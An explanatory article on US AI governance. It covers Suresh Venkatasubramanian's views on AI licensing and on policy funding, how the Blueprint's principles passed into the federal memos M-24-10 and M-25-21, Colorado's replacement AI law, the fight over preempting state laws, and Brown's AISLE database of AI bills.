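In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative framework that would make companies get a government licence before working on advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require such licences. Venkatasubramanian thought limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead. He summarised the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

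Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued the reverse. He told Politico that rules for frontier models, the most advanced ones, would impose special costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would not have to comply, and so would gain an advantage.

Each could be right about different companies. If a licence is required only above some level of computing power, a small firm far below that level pays nothing, as Levine said. The company most likely to threaten the leaders is a challenger about to cross that level. It faces much the same paperwork as OpenAI but has less money to pay for it. The effect on competition therefore depends on where the government sets the threshold and how much compliance costs. The industry was also divided on licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,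 publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

The federal government has since taken a voluntary approach, so neither prediction has really been tested. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which agencies will measure AI models' hacking abilities by a classified process and help choose "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models. Both processes are internal to government, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so outsiders will find it hard to check how officials decide. The arrangement falls far short of licensing, but it could still raise Venkatasubramanian's question of who gets access to the most powerful systems.

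### Who pays for the advice

His last premise was about influence. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By October 2023, each of the three senators leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

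Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Venkatasubramanian thought lawmakers might adopt the network's policies without knowing about such conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme does not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risk, or direct them to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active role in selecting or placing them, and that it also funded people who did not share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that money motivated the group, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Hiday said RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

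These answers leave some gaps. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though the document also said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was expected. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who said he had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, asked email recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal was not yet final.

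But "hidden" is too strong a word for the fellowships themselves, because Horizon listed placements on its website. Foundations also pay for government expertise on both sides of the debate, as Friedler's grants at OSTP show. The more specific worry about Open Philanthropy is its links to companies that the proposed laws would regulate, and fuller disclosure would be a sensible response.

We also can't judge whether a warning is true from who funded the people giving it. For example, in the two months after Matheny's Senate testimony, RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the Georgetown research centre he founded. A senator might reasonably want to know that, but would still have to decide whether Matheny was right about cyberattacks.

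### Safeguards as a help to innovation

Venkatasubramanian also made a positive case to Schumer's AI forum on 24 October 2023. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), he called the supposed conflict between fairness and innovation a "false choice". Researchers trying to explain AI decisions to the people affected produced tools that scientists now use to make discoveries in chemistry and cosmology. Work on privacy lets statisticians analyse census data without exposing individuals. IBM distributes a system that includes one of his own methods for reducing bias.

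These examples show that research on safeguards can be useful well beyond its original purpose. They are weaker evidence that regulation helps innovation, because much of the work came from universities rather than companies obeying a rule. The census is a better example, since the law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential.

His argument about incentives is more persuasive. Executives and engineers had repeatedly told him that a company gains nothing from safeguards if it then loses ground to rivals that don't adopt them, and that uncertainty about future rules was a reason to wait. A common rule would solve both problems. He compared it to road markings. In the town where he grew up, lanes were "merely suggestions", and traffic moved more slowly as a result.

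He also thought that self-evaluation was not enough and that companies should show their work to an independent authority, as makers of cars, planes, drugs and food already do without giving up their trade secrets. Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly wants governments to regulate AI like any other technology, according to *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026).

The comparison is in tension with Venkatasubramanian's objection to licensing. American regulators must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and approval is expensive enough to favour large firms. He could answer that approving a product is different from deciding who may develop one, and he did tell the senators that access to innovation "must be available to all of us". But giving any independent authority the power to block a product would raise a version of the problem he saw in licensing.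 He wanted public investment in computing resources for researchers, which would help newcomers build systems but would not remove the cost of getting them approved.

### What he has said since

Venkatasubramanian does not seem to have discussed extinction publicly in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether he still holds the view he gave Politico. The closest he came was at a webinar on government use of AI, where he urged state and local leaders to avoid extreme hype about both AI's promise and its dangers, and described many systems as "potentially useful and quite often unreliable" (Frueh (2025), in *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*). That fits his earlier scepticism, but he was advising agencies on what to buy and how to try it out, not assessing what future AI might do.

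The webinar was about guidance he had written with three co-authors for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (Ghani, Langston and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a problem instead of a product, consulting the public, and matching the strictness of the rules to the risk. It also recommends that agencies monitor systems throughout their use and be ready to retire them, and that oversight bodies have "enforceable authority". So his preference for outside checks has lasted, although the guidance leaves more room for experiment than his 2023 testimony did and recommends only light rules for low-risk tools.

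He has also worked on newer kinds of AI. A paper he wrote with his doctoral student Victor Ojewale won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI agents, according to Brown University's CNTR.

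## What happened to the Blueprint's ideas after January 2025

The Blueprint never became law, but by December 2024 federal agencies had to follow rules based partly on it. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025, keeping some protections and dropping others. Since then, most of the argument over binding rules for companies has been about state laws and whether Congress should override them.

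### How a white paper gained force

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the White House budget office to write minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Some of these were to be "derived from OSTP's Blueprint" and from a risk framework by the federal standards agency, NIST. The order listed public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring, and human consideration and remedies for people who get an adverse decision. Venkatasubramanian had wanted agencies to turn the principles into guidance, which a president can order without Congress.

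Shalanda Young, the budget office's director, issued memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last day of the office's 150-day deadline. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices it required or stop using the AI in question. The strictest practices applied to "rights-impacting" AI, which roughly meant AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights, opportunities or access to government services. Agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or interfere with critical work.

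For a federal agency using the CV filter from the earlier example, the Blueprint's advice about proxies was now an instruction. The agency had to compare the filter's performance across demographic groups, and it was supposed to check whether the filter could be using something like employment gaps as a stand-in for sex. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the filter for decisions. Venkatasubramanian and Friedler had worked on the same problem in their 2014 paper, though the memo, like the Blueprint, set no numerical threshold.

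The idea of giving notice also carried over. If the agency's use of AI led to an applicant's rejection, the agency had to notify her and tell her how to contact it and about any right to appeal. It had to explain the decision only if another rule already required an explanation, which is less than the Blueprint asked for.

The practices listed in Biden's order did not include the right to deal with a person instead of a machine, which panellists had requested in 2021, but Young added it. Agencies had to offer a convenient way to opt out "where practicable", except when they used the AI solely to detect fraud, handle cybersecurity incidents or investigate crimes.

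The memo, M-24-10, covered only the government's own use of AI, so a private employer could ignore it, and it gave the public no new rights. Its definition of AI, a term the Blueprint had avoided defining, excluded software that only follows rules written by people. A spreadsheet formula that decides who gets a housing benefit would therefore fall under the Blueprint but not under the memo.

### His view of the national security memorandum

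M-24-10 did not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices. On 24 October 2024 the White House released a separate memorandum on AI in national security and a companion framework with the detailed rules. Venkatasubramanian commented on both the next day in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, where he described himself as a co-author of the Blueprint.

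He called national security a "tricky 'out' for AI policy" and acknowledged that the Blueprint had contained such an exception. He said the memorandum would "kind of, maybe" place meaningful restrictions on these agencies. He liked its language on civil rights, but it had so many exceptions that he could not tell whether they were "holes big enough to drive an AI-generated nuclear bomb through" or would matter only in rare situations.

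He thought the framework was more promising. It prohibited certain uses, including some kinds of emotion detection, a technology his biometrics inquiry had covered in 2021. Its requirement of extra scrutiny for high-impact uses closely matched M-24-10. Overall, he was sceptical that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but "at least somewhat hopeful".

Others who commented for Just Security were more worried about secrecy. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought most of the prohibitions were very narrow and pointed out that almost all of the work would happen out of public view. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, noted that agencies did not have to report anything to Congress.

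Venkatasubramanian also praised the decision to put the details in the framework, because officials could update it more easily than the memorandum. That helps an administration that wants to strengthen the rules, but it lets another weaken them just as easily. M-24-10 was vulnerable too, because a new budget director could replace it without a vote in Congress.

### The reversal, January to April 2025

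President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), a general list of rescissions that opens with criticism of diversity programmes and Biden's border policy. His letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the revocation.

The Blueprint's page disappeared from the White House website at about the same time. A new administration normally replaces the whole site, so the removal was not necessarily a judgement on the Blueprint. Archived copies remain online. The Blueprint had no legal force, so Trump did not have to repeal it, and any agency or company can still follow it.

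Revoking Biden's 2023 order did not cancel what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force for another ten weeks. On 23 January Trump signed a second order (Federal Register, 2025) calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and gave the budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10 as necessary.

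M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on 3 April. The compliance deadline for M-24-10 had passed only four months earlier, so agencies had little time to show whether its protections worked. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

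### What the new memo kept and dropped

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the separate categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single "high-impact" category. The definition still covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on civil rights, privacy, or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. The new category is therefore fairly close to the Blueprint's test for which systems it covers, and the larger changes are in what agencies have to do.

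| Practice | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Test in conditions close to real use, and do not use the AI if the results fall short | Test before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes | Kept, in looser words |
| Impact assessment | Document purpose, benefits, risks and data | Document purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk | Kept, with additions |
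| Discrimination | Look for proxies, compare groups, reduce disparities | No separate practice; unlawful discrimination comes up under assessment and monitoring | Mostly dropped |
| Notice | Publish plain-language information and notify people of adverse decisions | Publish an inventory of AI uses | Individual notice dropped |
| Human review | Identify decisions that AI may not make without extra human oversight | Provide oversight "suitable" for the use | Reworded |
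| Appeal | Offer human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Offer a choice only in pilot projects, when possible | Dropped outside pilots |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |

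Brookings saw continuity between the two memos, and the Federation of American Scientists says the new one has similar elements but is more flexible and leaves more to each agency. Those descriptions are fair for testing and impact assessment. The new impact assessment is stricter in one respect, because a particular official has to sign to accept the risk.

It is less fair when applied to discrimination. An agency using the CV filter must still describe any data it holds about protected groups, say how it would deal with problems such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for violations of civil rights law. But the memo no longer requires the agency to compare the filter's performance for men and women or to look for proxies, and it is hard to see how the agency can plan for a disparity without measuring it.

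Dropping individual notice also weakens the appeal process that M-25-21 kept. A rejected applicant can ask for human review, but she may not know that software rejected her. Unless another law required notice, a federal agency could leave her in much the same position as the Medicaid client in the Blueprint's example.

Agencies also have more freedom to decide that the practices do not apply. Both memos list uses that agencies must presume are covered, and job screening is on the new list. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could exempt such a use, and only after a documented risk assessment. The officer then had to report the decision to the budget office within 30 days. Under the new memo, another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency shares it with the budget office on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of these decisions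 and of any waivers.

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the new practices. Because it had already rescinded M-24-10, an agency could go up to a year without having to show that it was following either memo's practices.

### Colorado and the other states

Venkatasubramanian had also hoped that state legislators would put the principles into their bills. A New York bill in the 2023–24 session, called the "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights," contained much the same protections as the Blueprint but did not pass. In December 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, also proposed an AI bill of rights, but his focused more on chatbots and children.

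Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems and would have required companies to take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act does not use the Blueprint's name but resembles its second principle, though the resemblance does not prove that legislators took the idea from OSTP. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, which also describes heavy criticism from industry and a legal challenge in federal court.

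Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, only weeks before the original law's start date (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It will apply from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

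Colorado made almost the opposite choice from the federal government. It kept notice and human review but dropped the special duty on discrimination, whereas M-25-21 dropped individual notice. A private employer in Colorado that used the CV filter would still have to obey ordinary discrimination law, but the AI law would not separately require it to check for disparities in advance.

The new law also moves closer to the Blueprint in scope. It regulates "automated decision making technology" that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, where the old law regulated high-risk AI systems. The Blueprint's scope test is similar but uses "meaningfully", and courts may find "materially" just as hard to interpret.

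### The fight over preemption

Federal pressure on the states grew while Colorado was reconsidering its law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in particular. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump needed Congress to preempt state laws on the scale he wanted. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to do so.

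Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the 2024 AI law ever since Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The replacement had broad support from both parties. Pressure from Washington may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

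The word "development" matters here because Colorado's new law is about how companies use software to make decisions, so on a natural reading the House draft would leave most of it alone. The draft would be more likely to affect state laws about how companies build the most powerful models. A federal bill focused on catastrophic risk could therefore leave states free to work on the harms that Venkatasubramanian cares about most. But it would not itself require protections for the people these systems make decisions about, which he asked Congress for in 2023.

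In September 2026 a Senate draft went further on safety. Its negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, though neither draft can do so unless Congress passes it. Which laws it would override depends on the final wording, because a broad clause could reach laws like Colorado's and a narrow one might not.

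### Tracking the bills

Venkatasubramanian now studies this legislation as well as arguing about it. His centre at Brown runs AISLE, a public database of state and federal AI bills. The team began work on it in 2023 and launched the portal early in 2026. In September 2026, he and Serena Booth, another Brown computer scientist, appeared on the Trending Globally podcast episode *AI and public policy*.

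Seventeen undergraduates and five graduate students do most of the scoring by reading the bills and answering a questionnaire, mostly with yes or no. According to Brown University, each bill's profile shows the percentage of questions answered yes in six areas: accountability and transparency, data protection, bias and discrimination, education, synthetic content (such as deepfakes), and the labour force. The university counts 159 questions, while CNTR counts 158 in seven categories. The extra category is probably the general questions about matters such as definitions and enforcement.

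Venkatasubramanian told Brown University that the team aimed to show "what kinds of topics each bill covers", not to judge which bills were good or bad. Readers could still take a high percentage of yes answers as a sign of a strong bill, when it only shows how many topics the bill covers. The first version of the questionnaire, published by CNTR (2025), has seven main questions on bias. A bill that only defines algorithmic discrimination and lists the protected traits would get two yeses, or 29%. A bill that restricted discriminatory systems without defining the term might get only one, or 14%, although it would do more for a rejected job applicant.

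Some of the questions reflect the Blueprint's concerns, such as whether a bill requires impact assessments and ongoing checks for bias. Others cover policies that Venkatasubramanian has criticised or shown little interest in, such as licensing, kill switches and bans on AI that could cause a catastrophe. The questionnaire also quotes a New York bill that exempts calculators and spreadsheets if they "do not materially affect the rights, liberties, safety or welfare of any human". This is another version of the Blueprint's scope test, and it might well cover the housing formula.

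In the launch post for its database, CNTR says that legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in three years, but also that its library holds over 5,000. The smaller number matches the team's earlier analysis of trends in more than a thousand bills from 2023 to 2025. The library includes every AI-related bill listed in LegiScan, a larger legislative database, so its criteria are probably much broader. The larger number may therefore include many bills that barely concern AI. CNTR says that some of the bills it saw had little in them beyond the word "AI" in the title.

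At launch, the team had evaluated about 100 bills, or roughly 2% of the library. Its main findings so far come from the earlier version of the questionnaire, and some appeared in a January 2026 report with the ACLU. The team found that legislators were paying more attention to synthetic content and that ideas were spreading between states, partly through "template" bills that legislators adapt. The finding about how ideas spread is relevant to the Blueprint, but the team has not yet shown how many bills copied from the Blueprint.
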